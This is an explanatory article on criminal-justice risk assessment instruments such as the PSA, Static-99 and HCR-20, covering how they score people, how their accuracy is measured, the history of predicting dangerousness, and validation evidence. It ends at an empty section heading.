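# Risk assessment instruments in criminal justice: how they sort people by predicted danger, and how accurate they are

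## What is a risk assessment instrument, and how does it sort people?

A risk assessment instrument is a fixed list of items that an assessor scores to estimate or categorise a person's risk of a particular outcome, such as a new offence, a new violent offence or a missed court date. Most items are facts about the person's past, such as age at arrest, earlier convictions and missed hearings. Criminal justice systems around the world use more than 200 of these instruments, and a single system may assess the same person with several of them.

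The first score can come at arrest. Police in New Jersey choose between a summons, which lets the person go home with a court date, and a complaint-warrant, which sends them to jail until a court has ruled on release. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Directive 2016-6 v2.0* made the warrant the presumed choice for anyone at or above a set score. At the bail stage, a score can help determine whether a defendant waits for trial at home, at home under monitoring, or in jail. Some American judges also see a score at sentencing, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed in 2016 provided that it came with warnings about its limits. Probation officers use scores to set how closely they supervise someone, and prisons use them to choose a security level, which affects how freely prisoners can move and what work they can do. Parole boards weigh scores when they consider early release. A score can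 also affect whether a secure psychiatric hospital discharges a patient. The score is usually only advice to the official who decides, but that advice may be a recommendation to detain.

### Four ways of judging risk

Unaided judgement means that a psychiatrist or parole board member reads the file, perhaps talks to the person, and then forms a view, without a set list of factors to consider or a rule for weighing them. This practice is older than risk assessment instruments, and researchers usually compare the instruments with it.

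An actuarial instrument combines risk factors by a fixed rule rather than by the assessor's judgment. Static-99R, which assessors use for men convicted of sexual offences, has ten items, including age at release, the number of earlier sexual offences and whether any victim was a stranger. The points add up to a total between −3 and 12. Published tables convert the total into a risk category and an expected rate of reoffending, so assessors who score the items the same way get the same result.

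Structured professional judgement uses a list of factors but no fixed rule for combining them into a risk level. With the HCR-20, which is common in forensic psychiatry, the assessor rates twenty factors: ten from the person's history, five about their present mental state and five about their future circumstances, such as housing and support. The assessor then considers how each factor bears on this particular person and judges whether the risk is low, moderate or high.

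Machine-learned scores come from software that searches past cases for the combination of facts that best separated people who reoffended from those who did not. COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used, is the most commonly cited example, though it fits this description only loosely. Its maker has described its violence scale as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and histories of violence, non-compliance and trouble with school or work, which is close to an ordinary actuarial score. It differs in practice because the company treats the algorithm as a trade secret, so a defendant cannot recalculate the score.

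### One defendant, scored

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an actuarial instrument for decisions about release before trial, is public, so anyone can work through a case with it. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, according to *Implementing the PSA*, a page from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that promotes the instrument. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, created the PSA in 2013 from records of 1.5 million cases. The initiative's *Pretrial Readiness* explains that only about half were usable, because in the others the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. A person held in jail until trial cannot miss a hearing or commit an offence on release, so there is no outcome to learn from. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

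The developers used logistic regression, a standard method that estimates how much each fact multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other facts stay the same. Christopher Lowenkamp, who worked on the instrument, explained in a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) that they then rounded those multipliers to make the scoring easier. The resulting instrument uses nine items to produce separate scores for missing court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest.

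Daniel, an invented defendant, is 20. Police arrest him for aggravated assault after a fight in a car park; nobody had a gun. He is already awaiting trial for shoplifting, and eight months ago he missed a hearing in that case, so the court issued a warrant. He has no convictions. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means that the item does not count towards that score.

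| Item | Daniel | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 20 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | Yes | – | – | 2 |
| Current violent offence and aged 20 or younger | Yes | – | – | 1 |
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | No | 0 | – | 0 |
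| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence of 14 days or more in jail or prison | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **3 of 7** | **6 of 13** | **4 of 7** |
| **Scaled score, 1 to 6** | | **4** | **4** | **4: violence flag** |

(The two extra rows are sub-items, which the software fills in from the others. Courts have to use software: Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid scoring by hand, to avoid human error.)

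For missed court and new arrest, a published conversion turns the total into a score from 1 to 6, which the court sees. For violence, the court sees only a flag, which appears at four points or more. Daniel has exactly four, although he has never been convicted. The shoplifting charge, which is still unproven, accounts for one of those four points and half of his points for a new arrest.

Nobody interviewed Daniel for this assessment. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) allows assessors to use only adult criminal and court records, not anything the person tells them. If Daniel missed his hearing because he was in hospital, the missed hearing still counts, and someone has to tell the judge why he was absent.

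The flag's effect on Daniel depends on where he is. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) takes staff through twelve steps. The early steps are based only on the charge and cover murder, certain firearm offences and similar charges, none of which applies to Daniel. The fifth covers anyone who scores 6 for missed court or new arrest. The sixth covers anyone with both a violence flag and a violent current charge. Daniel has both, so his preliminary recommendation is "No Release Recommended". It becomes final because his charge is serious enough to make him legally eligible for detention, though the judge may still release him.

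Suppose instead that the fight had happened a few weeks later, after his 21st birthday. He loses one point for violence, which removes the flag. His other two scores stay the same, and the recommendation from a grid that combines them is release under monitoring. In New Jersey, monitoring ranges from a monthly phone call to calls and meetings every other week, with electronic monitoring or home detention at the top level.

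Other jurisdictions attach different consequences to the same four points. Under Arizona Courts' *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015), a flag led to a recommendation of maximum conditions if the judge released the person. A City of New Orleans framework moved a flagged defendant up one risk level. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative behind the PSA, objects to part of this. Its *Promoting Success* says a local grid "should never include detention" because detention is a legal question for a judge to settle at a hearing, and its *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises against automatically moving people to stricter release levels based on the charge. The statistical part of the process produces only the score. Local policy turns that score into a recommendation, and jurisdictions using the same instrument have written quite different policies.

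### Where people made the choices

Designers also make policy choices before they fit a regression, because they have to decide what the instrument will predict. The PSA predicts arrest, not offending, so a person who commits a robbery and is never caught counts as a success, and a person whom police arrest by mistake counts as a failure. Designers also have to define "violent". The PSA defines it as causing or attempting to cause physical injury through force, and each jurisdiction turns that definition into a list of offences. *Public Safety Assessment Tool (PSA) Violent Offense Flag* (Chief Probation Officers of California, 2025) does this section by section for California's penal code, and includes only some subdivisions of the law on crimes against elderly people.

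The follow-up period is another choice, and a "10% risk" means little without it. The PSA covers the time between release and the end of the case, so people in slower courts have more time in which they could be arrested. Users of Static-99R commonly look at five or ten years.

The cut-off is the score at or above which a person counts as high risk. Daniel could have scored anywhere from 0 to 7 violence points, and the developers set the cut-off at 4. A regression can estimate how much risk rises with each point, but people have to decide how much risk justifies a flag. They can move a cut-off even when the risk at each score hasn't changed, as happened with New Jersey's rule for police. The original directive presumed a warrant from a score of 4 on either the missed-court or the new-arrest scale, and the revised version lowered this to 3. The New Jersey Attorney General said the change brought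 the directive into line with the courts' framework, which recommended monitoring from a score of 3.

### Counting the hits and the misses

To see how well a cut-off works, researchers wait until the follow-up period ends, then count the people in each of four groups, one for each combination of the two possible labels and two possible outcomes.

A study of the PSA in Harris County, Texas, gives realistic rates to fill them with. Among more than 60,000 cases, 10.2% of people with the violence flag had a new violent arrest, against 3.6% of people without it, according to the summary in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research*. Suppose that 200 people in every 1,000 carry the flag. That share is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Rounded to whole people, the count comes out like this:

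| | New violent arrest | No new violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 29 | 771 | 800 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures of accuracy for a single cut-off are calculated from these numbers. They differ in which group of people is the denominator. Here, "reoffend" means a new arrest for a violent crime.

| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Result |
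|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of everyone assessed who reoffend | 49 ÷ 1,000 | 4.9% |
| Sensitivity | Among those who reoffend, the share flagged | 20 ÷ 49 | 41% |
| False positive rate | Among those who do not reoffend, the share flagged | 180 ÷ 951 | 19% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Among those flagged, the share who reoffend | 20 ÷ 200 | 10% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Among those not flagged, the share who do not reoffend | 771 ÷ 800 | 96% |
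| Likelihood ratio | Sensitivity divided by false positive rate | 0.408 ÷ 0.189 | 2.2 |
| Number needed to detain | One divided by PPV | 1 ÷ 0.10 | 10 |

The false positive rate is the one most likely to mislead. Here it is 19%, because 180 of the 951 people who had no new violent arrest were flagged. It is easily misread as the share of flags that were wrong, which was 90%, because those 180 people were among only 200 flagged. The share of wrong flags is always one minus the PPV, and the gap between it and the false positive rate tends to widen as the outcome gets rarer. Official guidance does not always distinguish the two. *What is Validation?*, a guide from the US Department of Justice's Bureau of Justice Assistance, suggests asking how frequently a tool wrongly predicts high risk, and either figure could answer that.

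A defender of the instrument would object to the word "wrong", because the flag means only that someone is likelier than others to have a new violent arrest. Flagged people in Harris County had one nearly three times as often as the rest. The likelihood ratio of 2.2 expresses the same kind of gain. Before anyone looks at the flag, the odds of a new violent arrest are 49 to 951, or about 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 2.2 gives roughly 1 to 9, which is the 20 to 180 in the top row. If a court detained everyone with the flag, it would hold ten people for each one who would otherwise have had a new violent arrest, and the table can't show whether that is acceptable.

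The NPV of 96% is only slightly higher than the 95% of all 1,000 people who had no new violent arrest, so calling everybody safe would have been right almost as often.

Lowering the cut-off flags more people, both those who go on to reoffend and those who do not, so sensitivity and the false positive rate both rise. Researchers therefore like a measure that does not depend on any one cut-off, usually the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC can be calculated even for a simple flag. In the table above, only the person who reoffended is flagged in 33% of such pairs, only the other person is flagged in 11%, and the remaining 56% are ties, which gives an AUC of 0.61.

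The AUC depends only on the order in which an instrument ranks people, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are correct. An instrument could double every probability and keep the same AUC, but it would lose calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates. The Bureau of Justice Assistance gives the example of people with a predicted risk of 40%. If the instrument is well calibrated, about 40 in every 100 of them reoffend.

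Calibration also has to be checked in each place that uses an instrument. Where the PSA's developers built and tested it, people with the lowest scores succeeded about 90% of the time. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns that a county adopting the PSA does not know its own success rate at first. The county has to start using the scores and then count how many people with each score succeed.

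## Why is danger thought to be identifiable in advance?

A violence flag from an instrument such as the PSA means only that people with similar records, in similar circumstances, go on to have a violent arrest more often than other people do. But a judge can also take it to mean that this person is dangerous in roughly the sense that a glass is fragile, with a property that an expert could detect by looking carefully enough. The instrument doesn't measure such a property. In Harris County, one in ten people with the flag had a new violent arrest, and a judge couldn't tell from the flag which people those would be.

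If danger is a trait that experts can recognise, most of the people they pick out should turn violent once released. But if people differ only in their chance of violence, an expert can rank everyone correctly and still find that most of those at the top never hurt anybody, because violence also depends on whether they are drinking, whom they live with and who picks a fight with them. No evidence could refute the claim that these people have the trait but never show it, like a fragile glass that nobody drops. A court deciding whether to lock a person up would still need to know how often the trait shows.

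### How danger became a medical question

Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, argued in *About the concept of the "dangerous individual" in 19th-century legal psychiatry* (1978) that the idea of a recognisable dangerous person is fairly recent. He traced it to a handful of killings that courts in the early 1800s could not explain. In 1825 Henriette Cornier, a servant in Paris, persuaded a neighbour to leave a small child with her and then cut off the child's head. She had no motive and showed none of the raving or delusion that people then took for madness.

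Psychiatrists could diagnose a killer with homicidal monomania, a form of insanity whose only symptom might be the killing itself. Foucault argued that this diagnosis helped the profession, because if an illness could stay hidden until the patient killed someone, the public needed specialists who could spot it sooner. Psychiatrists later dropped monomania, but by the end of the nineteenth century criminologists were urging courts to give more weight to the risk an offender posed and less to his guilt. Foucault linked this to a change in civil law, which had begun to make businesses pay for accidents that were nobody's fault, on the ground that they had created the risk. Applied to crime, the same reasoning lets the state act against someone for what he is. In lectures from 1975, published in English as *Abnormal* (2003), Foucault argued that expert witnesses use a defendant's life story to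 show how he "already resembles his crime before he has committed it".

Foucault's account is a history of an idea, and it can't show whether the psychiatrists were right. Historians have also moved on from parts of it. According to *Dangerousness and the Dangerous Individual in French Historiography*, researchers since the late 2000s have looked more at patients' own views and at conflicts that Foucault paid little attention to. His account does explain why courts were asking doctors who was dangerous long before anyone had counted how often the doctors were right.

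### Two court orders that tested the doctors

Counting was hard because of selective labels: doctors kept the patients they thought dangerous locked up, so there was little to count.

New York had moved a prisoner named Johnnie Baxstrom to a psychiatric hospital run by its prison department, and it kept him there after his sentence ended. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966) the US Supreme Court held that the state had denied him the jury review that it gave other people facing civil commitment. The ruling led the state to transfer 967 patients in the same position from its two hospitals for the criminally insane to ordinary civil hospitals, without doctors selecting them as safe to move. Steadman, a sociologist who studied the transfers, pointed out that officials had considered these patients among the most dangerous mental patients they had.

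Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed the group for about four and a half years. Roughly 20% assaulted someone in that time, in hospital or outside. Fewer than 3% went back to prison or to a hospital for the criminally insane, according to an encyclopedia entry on the case, *Baxstrom v. Herold*. Over an average of two and a half years, courts convicted nine of 121 patients released from the civil hospitals, only one of them for a violent crime.

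Something similar happened in Pennsylvania after *Dixon v. Attorney General* (1971), in which a federal court ruled against how the state held patients at Farview State Hospital. Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby followed 586 of these patients. About 14% of those who reached the community injured someone within four years.

Neither case is a good test of prediction. Many of the patients were middle-aged by then, after years in institutions, and violence declines with age. Most of the Baxstrom patients went first to another hospital, where staff could still restrain them. Some had probably stayed locked up because no doctor had reassessed them for a long time. A psychiatrist who called a man dangerous at 25 may have been right at the time, but defending the prediction this way means giving up the idea that dangerousness is a lasting trait, which was the reason for still holding him at 50.

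John Monahan, an American psychologist, reviewed the research in *The Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981) and concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one in three of their predictions of violence over several years, a PPV of 33% at best. The predictions were about mentally ill people in institutions who had already been violent. Violence is relatively common in that group, which makes it easier to predict correctly.

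### The Supreme Court lets the predictions in

Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a jury could hear predictions like these before deciding whether to impose a death sentence. Texas had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. State law required the jurors to decide whether he would probably commit more violence and remain a threat to society. According to the Court's opinion in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the prosecution called two psychiatrists who had never examined Barefoot and asked them about a hypothetical man. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute".

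Grigson said he was unfamiliar with most of the research on such predictions, and that only a "small minority group" of psychiatrists accepted its conclusions. The jury took an hour to reach its answer. The American Psychiatric Association later told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists get about two in three long-term predictions of violence wrong, and that the profession considered it an established fact that such predictions are unreliable. The dissent in *Barefoot v. Estelle* relied heavily on that evidence.

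The majority admitted the testimony anyway, without finding that psychiatrists could predict danger accurately. It reasoned that courts already had to predict behaviour when they set bail or considered parole, and that it would make little sense to let everyone except psychiatrists give an opinion. It added that nobody had shown that psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time". The defence could cross-examine them and call its own experts, and the jury could decide whom to believe.

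That last step is the weak one because it assumes that jurors discount a confident doctor's testimony as much as the research says they should. Almost three decades later, the American and Texas psychological associations argued in their *Coble v. Texas* brief that jurors find unstructured expert testimony far too persuasive. They described structured tools as "modestly but consistently more reliable". In *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, Perlin (2024) called *Barefoot* the Court's most criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history.

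### A few people do commit most of the violence

People who think the dangerous can be identified in advance can rightly point out that a small share of people commit much of the violence. *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), by Marvin Wolfgang and colleagues, traced the police records of 9,945 boys born in 1945 who grew up in Philadelphia. About 6% of them (627 boys) had five or more recorded offences, and they accounted for over half of all the offences in the group.

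The Swedish figures are more striking and cover a whole country. In *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) examined the convictions from 1973 to 2004 of almost 2.4 million people born between 1958 and 1980. Of these people, 3.9% had at least one violent conviction, and the 1.0% with three or more accounted for 63.2% of all violent convictions.

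Luck alone would have produced far less concentration. If everyone in the Swedish cohort had faced the same risk and convictions had fallen at random, about 350 people would have had three or more. The actual number was 24,342. People plainly differ in how likely they are to be violent, and the differences last for years. The chance of another conviction also rose with each one, from 44% after the first to 59% after the second and 68% after the third.

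The 1% are defined as the people who had collected three convictions by the end of 2004, so nobody could have listed them in 1980. An official can only choose a point, such as a first conviction, and treat everyone who reaches it as a future persistent offender. Falk and colleagues published counts that make it possible to check how well that would have worked.

| Whom an official picks out | People picked out | Share of them who reach three violent convictions | Share of all persistent offenders found |
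|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the cohort | 2,393,765 | 1% | 100% |
| Anyone with a first violent conviction | 93,642 | 26% | 100% |
| Anyone with a first violent conviction at age 15 to 18 | 29,648 | 36% | 44% |
| Anyone with a second violent conviction | 41,257 | 59% | 100% |

Falk and colleagues suggested that it should be possible to identify those most at risk as early as adolescence, because an early first conviction was one of the best predictors of persistence. Selecting teenagers on this basis raises the share who reach a third conviction from 26% to 36%. Nearly two in three of those selected would therefore never have reached a third conviction, and more than half of the eventual persistent offenders would have been missed because they started later.

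Waiting improves the odds of identifying the right people, but by then much of the violence has already happened. Falk and colleagues calculated that ending every violent career at the third conviction would prevent 53% of all violent convictions. This appears to be a mistake, because the figure counts all the violent convictions of people who had four or more, including their first three, which would already have happened. Without those, the same data give 32%. That is still a lot of violence, but it assumes an intervention that works every time.

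People with only one or two violent convictions accounted for about 40% of the convictions for aggravated violence, the category that includes murder. Falk and colleagues described first offences as "particularly difficult to predict".

### Trying to pick out the few beforehand

American policymakers had a chance to act on this kind of concentration in the 1980s. In a 1982 report with Allan Abrahamse, the RAND Corporation researcher Peter Greenwood proposed "selective incapacitation", which meant giving longer sentences to the robbers and burglars who offend most often and shorter ones to the rest. The aim was to reduce crime with the same number of prison places. The two researchers had asked about 2,200 prisoners in California, Michigan and Texas what crimes they had committed before their arrest. They used the answers to build a scale of seven yes-or-no items, including drug use, unemployment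 and convictions before the age of 16. Anyone for whom four or more were true counted as a high-rate offender. Greenwood estimated that California could cut robberies by about 15 to 20% without imprisoning more robbers.

But the scale had only matched prisoners to crimes they had already committed. To test whether it could predict future crimes, Greenwood and Susan Turner checked the Californian prisoners' new arrests after their release. In a 1987 study subtitled *Why the High-Rate Offenders Are Hard to Predict*, they reported that the scale did a poor job of identifying the men who would go on to be the most active offenders.

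One likely reason is that people's rates of offending change. A man tends to go to prison after a period of frequent offending, perhaps when he is using heroin and out of work, so a survey about those months records his offending near its peak. Two years after release he may or may not be sober and employed, but his answers on the scale still describe the earlier period.

### Why the belief survives

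Danger looks easy to recognise in hindsight. In April 2022 police charged Joshua Jacques with murdering a family of four. He was on licence at the time, meaning he was out of prison but still under probation supervision. The Probation Service normally reviews its own handling of such cases, but the justice secretary asked for an outside review, which became HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Independent serious further offence review of Joshua Jacques* (2024).

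When reviewers open the file of someone who has committed violence, they already know the outcome, and each missed appointment looks like a warning. Many people who never become violent also miss appointments, but nobody orders a review of their files. In a 1996 experiment, Susan and Gary LaBine gave people accounts of a therapist treating a possibly dangerous patient, changing only the outcome. Readers who learned that the patient had become violent were more likely to call the therapist negligent.

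Reviews do find real failings. The probation inspectorate has estimated that 44% of assessments of the harm that people leaving prison might do are inaccurate or incomplete, according to AOL's *Nearly half of prisoners who commit serious crimes after release*. The headline refers to another figure, which is harder to interpret: 48% of the serious further offences committed by released prisoners since 2010 followed a rating of low or medium risk. Low and medium ratings may cover most of the people released, in which case even a small chance of a serious offence by each person would add up to many offences, so assessors may not have missed half the dangerous people. The figure also leaves out everyone whom assessors rated as high risk and who then did nothing serious.

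*Serious further offences*, an earlier study of people who had committed such offences, found that most had been in the medium range and that no clear features set them apart from the wider probation caseload. This evidence is weak because the study had no proper comparison group. It did find some recurring circumstances, including habitually carrying weapons.

Mistaken releases are also much easier to see than mistaken detentions. When an official releases someone who then kills, there is a victim, a trial and often an inquiry that covers the official's decision. When an official detains someone who would have harmed nobody, nothing happens, just as when the detention was necessary, and the prisoner can't prove which it was. An official could make this second mistake throughout a career and never see a case that revealed it, which is why the Baxstrom patients were so informative. The chief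 inspector rightly wrote in HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) that the risks in the caseload "can never be fully eliminated", but this is little help to an official whose decision is in the newspapers.

### The British attempt to predict homicide

In April 2025 the civil liberties charity Statewatch revealed that the UK Ministry of Justice was running a "Homicide Prediction Project". Documents it obtained under freedom of information law showed that Greater Manchester Police had agreed to share data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* reported that the people included victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. Officials expected "health markers", such as records of mental illness, addiction and self-harm, to have "significant predictive power", and referred to the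 system's "future operationalisation". The ministry replied that the project was for research only and used data on people with convictions, and that a report would follow "in due course", according to ZME Science's *UK is testing a murder prediction tool and it's seriously alarming*.

*Risk of serious violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, published on 16 December 2025, covers 274,811 people in England and Wales who had at least one conviction and a completed risk assessment before 2015. Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) checked which of them were convicted of serious violence over the next nine years.

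By this point, the researchers were mostly no longer trying to predict homicide itself. England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year, and most of the killers are not on probation, so they counted other offences that caused death or serious harm, leaving out sexual and driving offences. They chose the nine-year period partly so that the outcome would not be too rare. Even so, only 4.2% of the group had been convicted of such an offence by the end.

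They started with more than 1,500 variables and tested several kinds of model. At the cut-off matching the ministry's existing tool, their preferred model gave these results on data that it had not seen before:

- Of the men it flagged, 18% went on to a conviction for serious violence, about four times the average for men in the study.
- Of the women it flagged, 4.5% did, or roughly one in 22. (The report's text gives one in 15, which is about midway between this and the better result on the data used to build the model. The women's test group was small, so either figure is shaky.)

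The published figures for men also imply that the model flagged only about a fifth of those who later committed serious violence. The rest were in the much larger group it did not flag.

Health information mattered less than officials had expected. No health variable made the top 100 for men, though Setchi and colleagues cautioned that the health records, which were often self-reported, may have been too poor. The police data did not significantly improve the predictions either, but they covered only about 8% of the group. The most precise warning sign for men was recorded violence in prison. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later, but more than four in five of them did not, as far as the courts know.

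Statewatch's suspicion about future use was partly right. Setchi and colleagues said that their work had no immediate effect on anyone's case, but they recommended adding prison behaviour to the ministry's risk predictors and encouraged police forces to develop their own tools. They did not claim they could identify future killers. They wrote that serious violence depends on how people react to situations "they may or may not encounter in their lives", and that a model can only identify those who are more likely to react violently if such situations arise.

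## How accurate are the instruments on people they were not built on?

The Ministry of Justice researchers tested their model of serious violence on people whose records they had not used to build it. Researchers call this validation, and it is necessary because an instrument nearly always appears more accurate on the group used to build it. Designers who try hundreds of facts about a group of prisoners will find some that, by chance, separate those who reoffended from those who did not, and these chance patterns will not hold in the next group. External validation is a more demanding test in which researchers apply the finished instrument to people from another place or a later period and count who reoffends.

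Most instruments rank people by risk better than chance, though not by a wide margin. Few researchers have checked whether the estimated risks themselves are correct.

### How well do they rank people?

The most relevant evidence for criminal courts comes from Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*. They searched for validation studies of 11 widely used instruments and found 36, covering 597,665 people. Their main results come from the 16 studies with more than 500 participants that they classed as independent of the instrument's designers, in which AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Two of the 11 instruments had no eligible studies. Two others, including the OASys system that prisons and probation staff use in England and Wales, had eligible studies only from their own designers.

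Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, similarly reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 patients leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. Au, Naeem and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R*, covered 15 studies with 3,932 people in seven countries. The VRAG-R is a 2013 revision of an instrument first built on men in a maximum-security hospital in Ontario.

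| Instrument | Outcome | Pooled AUC (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSI-R | Mostly any reoffending | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) | Fazel and colleagues, 2022 |
| PCRA | Rearrest for any offence or for a serious one | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) | Fazel and colleagues, 2022 |
| Static-99 | Sexual reoffending | 0.66 (0.60–0.73) | Fazel and colleagues, 2022 |
| HCR-20, version 2 | Violent reoffending | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | Ogonah and colleagues |
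| VRAG | Violent reoffending | 0.69 (0.63–0.75) | Ogonah and colleagues |
| VRAG-R | Violent reoffending, including sexual | 0.72 (0.69–0.75) | Au and colleagues |
| VRAG-R | Sexual reoffending | 0.65 (0.61–0.68) | Au and colleagues |

The sentencing review included more large independent studies of the LSI-R, a 54-item actuarial instrument, than of any other instrument. The LSI-R scores a reoffender above a non-reoffender about 64 times in 100 (an AUC of about 0.64). The PCRA, which American federal probation officers use, had the highest AUC, but that figure comes from only two studies.

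No type of instrument is clearly ahead. The HCR-20 relies on structured professional judgement and the VRAG is actuarial, and they have the same AUC. Ogonah and colleagues also pooled results for the HCR-20's ten history items on their own, which reached 0.72. The intervals overlap, so the other ten items may do no harm, but these figures give no sign that they improve the ranking. (They may still help staff to plan treatment, which an AUC doesn't measure.)

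Instruments tend to be less accurate at predicting a particular kind of offence. The VRAG-R's designers recommended it as a replacement for their separate instrument for sexual offenders, but in the three studies of only sexual offenders, its AUC for new sexual offences was just 0.56 to 0.63. The same seems to be true of domestic violence. *Development and Validation of a Prediction Tool for Reoffending Risk* covers 27,456 people whom Swedish police had arrested for domestic violence. Its models ranked them well by their risk of any new conviction or any new violent conviction, but less well by their risk of another arrest for domestic violence.

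Accuracy also depends on the setting. In two studies of violence inside hospitals, the VRAG-R did not predict who would be violent. Most of the evidence is about men. Of the 50 studies of discharged patients, only two were of women alone, with 71 and 45 participants.

### How often are the labels right?

A judge who sees "high risk" needs to know how often people with that label reoffend, which an AUC doesn't measure. For *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) asked researchers who had run validation studies for the counts behind their results. The 73 samples came from 13 countries and included 24,847 people, of whom 24% offended over an average of about four years. The nine instruments included the HCR-20, the VRAG, the LSI-R and Static-99. The main analysis grouped people rated moderate risk with those rated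 high risk.

The figures below are medians across samples, except for the last column, which is one minus the median base rate.

| What the instrument predicts | Base rate | PPV | NPV | NPV from calling everyone low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 32% | 41% | 91% | 68% |
| Sexual offending | 17% | 23% | 93% | 83% |
| Any offending | 28% | 52% | 76% | 72% |

Of the people the violence instruments flagged, 59% were not known to have been violent afterwards, and of those the sexual-offending instruments flagged, 77% were not known to have committed another sexual offence. The positive predictive values (PPVs) also varied widely between samples. For violence, the middle half of the samples ranged from 27% to 60%, so a hospital or court can't safely rely on a figure from elsewhere.

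A defender of the instruments could argue that they don't need to be perfect, since doctors routinely use scores that rank people by risk about as well. Fazel and colleagues noted in 2012 that AUCs for the Framingham score, which predicts heart disease, range from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. They also noted that the comparison is weak because a violence score can lead to someone being detained for longer than necessary. Overestimating a patient's heart risk might instead lead them to take a pill they didn't need.

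Defenders also argue that the instruments are good at finding people who are safe to release. Fazel and colleagues broadly agreed, writing that the instruments "seem to identify low risk individuals with high levels of accuracy". An NPV of 91% is weaker support for this than it sounds, because a high NPV is easy to get when most people don't reoffend. The fair comparison is with the last column of the table, which gives the score for calling everybody low risk without using the instrument.

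The claim holds for violence. About 9% of the people labelled low risk were later violent, compared with 32% of everyone assessed. Fazel and colleagues proposed a measure called the "number safely discharged", which is how many people labelled low risk could be released for each one who is then violent. It was ten for the violence instruments. Releasing people without any instrument, at the same base rate, would give about two.

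For sexual offending the gain is smaller in percentage points, though the rate still falls from 17% overall to 7% among people labelled low risk. For offending in general there's hardly any gain, with 24% of the people labelled low risk reoffending, against 28% overall. One reason is that about half of those samples used a psychopathy checklist with a cut-off so high that most people counted as low risk.

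The violence instruments had the opposite problem, because they rated few people as low risk. They rated 92% of those who went on to be violent as moderate or high risk, but also 64% of those who did not. At a base rate of 32%, about 73 in every 100 people assessed are rated moderate or high risk and only 27 low. A low-risk label can be very reliable when it is used sparingly, but most of the people who would have been safe to release don't get it.

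The comparison is also less favourable where violence is rarer, as in the Harris County figures for the PSA. The samples in the 2012 review came largely from prisons and psychiatric hospitals, where nearly a third of people were violent again, so its good result for low-risk labels shouldn't be applied to everyone police arrest.

### When the ranking is right and the risk is wrong

In a courtroom report, an evaluator may convert a score into a percentage, the rate at which men with that score reoffend. That percentage depends on calibration, which researchers have rarely tested. Only two of the 36 studies in the 2022 sentencing review reported a measure of calibration, both for Static-99. One of the 50 studies of discharged forensic patients reported one, and two of the 15 VRAG-R studies reported a calibration test.

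The larger Static-99 study followed 17,455 men released from custody in one American state and counted arrests for sexual offences over five years. The instrument's tables predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as the researchers observed. A court relying on tables that give 1,000 men an average risk of 10% would expect 100 of them to reoffend. If the error is the same as in this study, only about 53 would, a rate of 5.3%.

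The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.75 to 2.07, so chance does not plausibly explain the discrepancy. One possible cause is that the tables are old. Reoffending rates have fallen in recent decades, so tables based on men released long ago will overstate the risk of men released now. Another possible cause is that researchers with only one state's records miss anyone arrested in another state. To the extent that this happened, the tables were more accurate than the ratio suggests.

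None of this would have shown up in an AUC, because halving every man's risk leaves the ranking unchanged. A probation service can still use the scores if it only wants to give its closest supervision to the riskiest tenth. But they are unsuitable for a court deciding whether someone's risk exceeds a fixed level, because men whose true risk is well below that level will appear to be above it.

The other Static-99 study, of 475 men in California, had a ratio of 1.3. Its interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so the rates in the tables could have been slightly too low, right, or almost double the true rate. Jurisdictions can correct a table once they have enough local outcomes. In 2022, Fazel and colleagues recommended that jurisdictions test any instrument independently when they first introduce it.

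### Why published accuracy tends to run high

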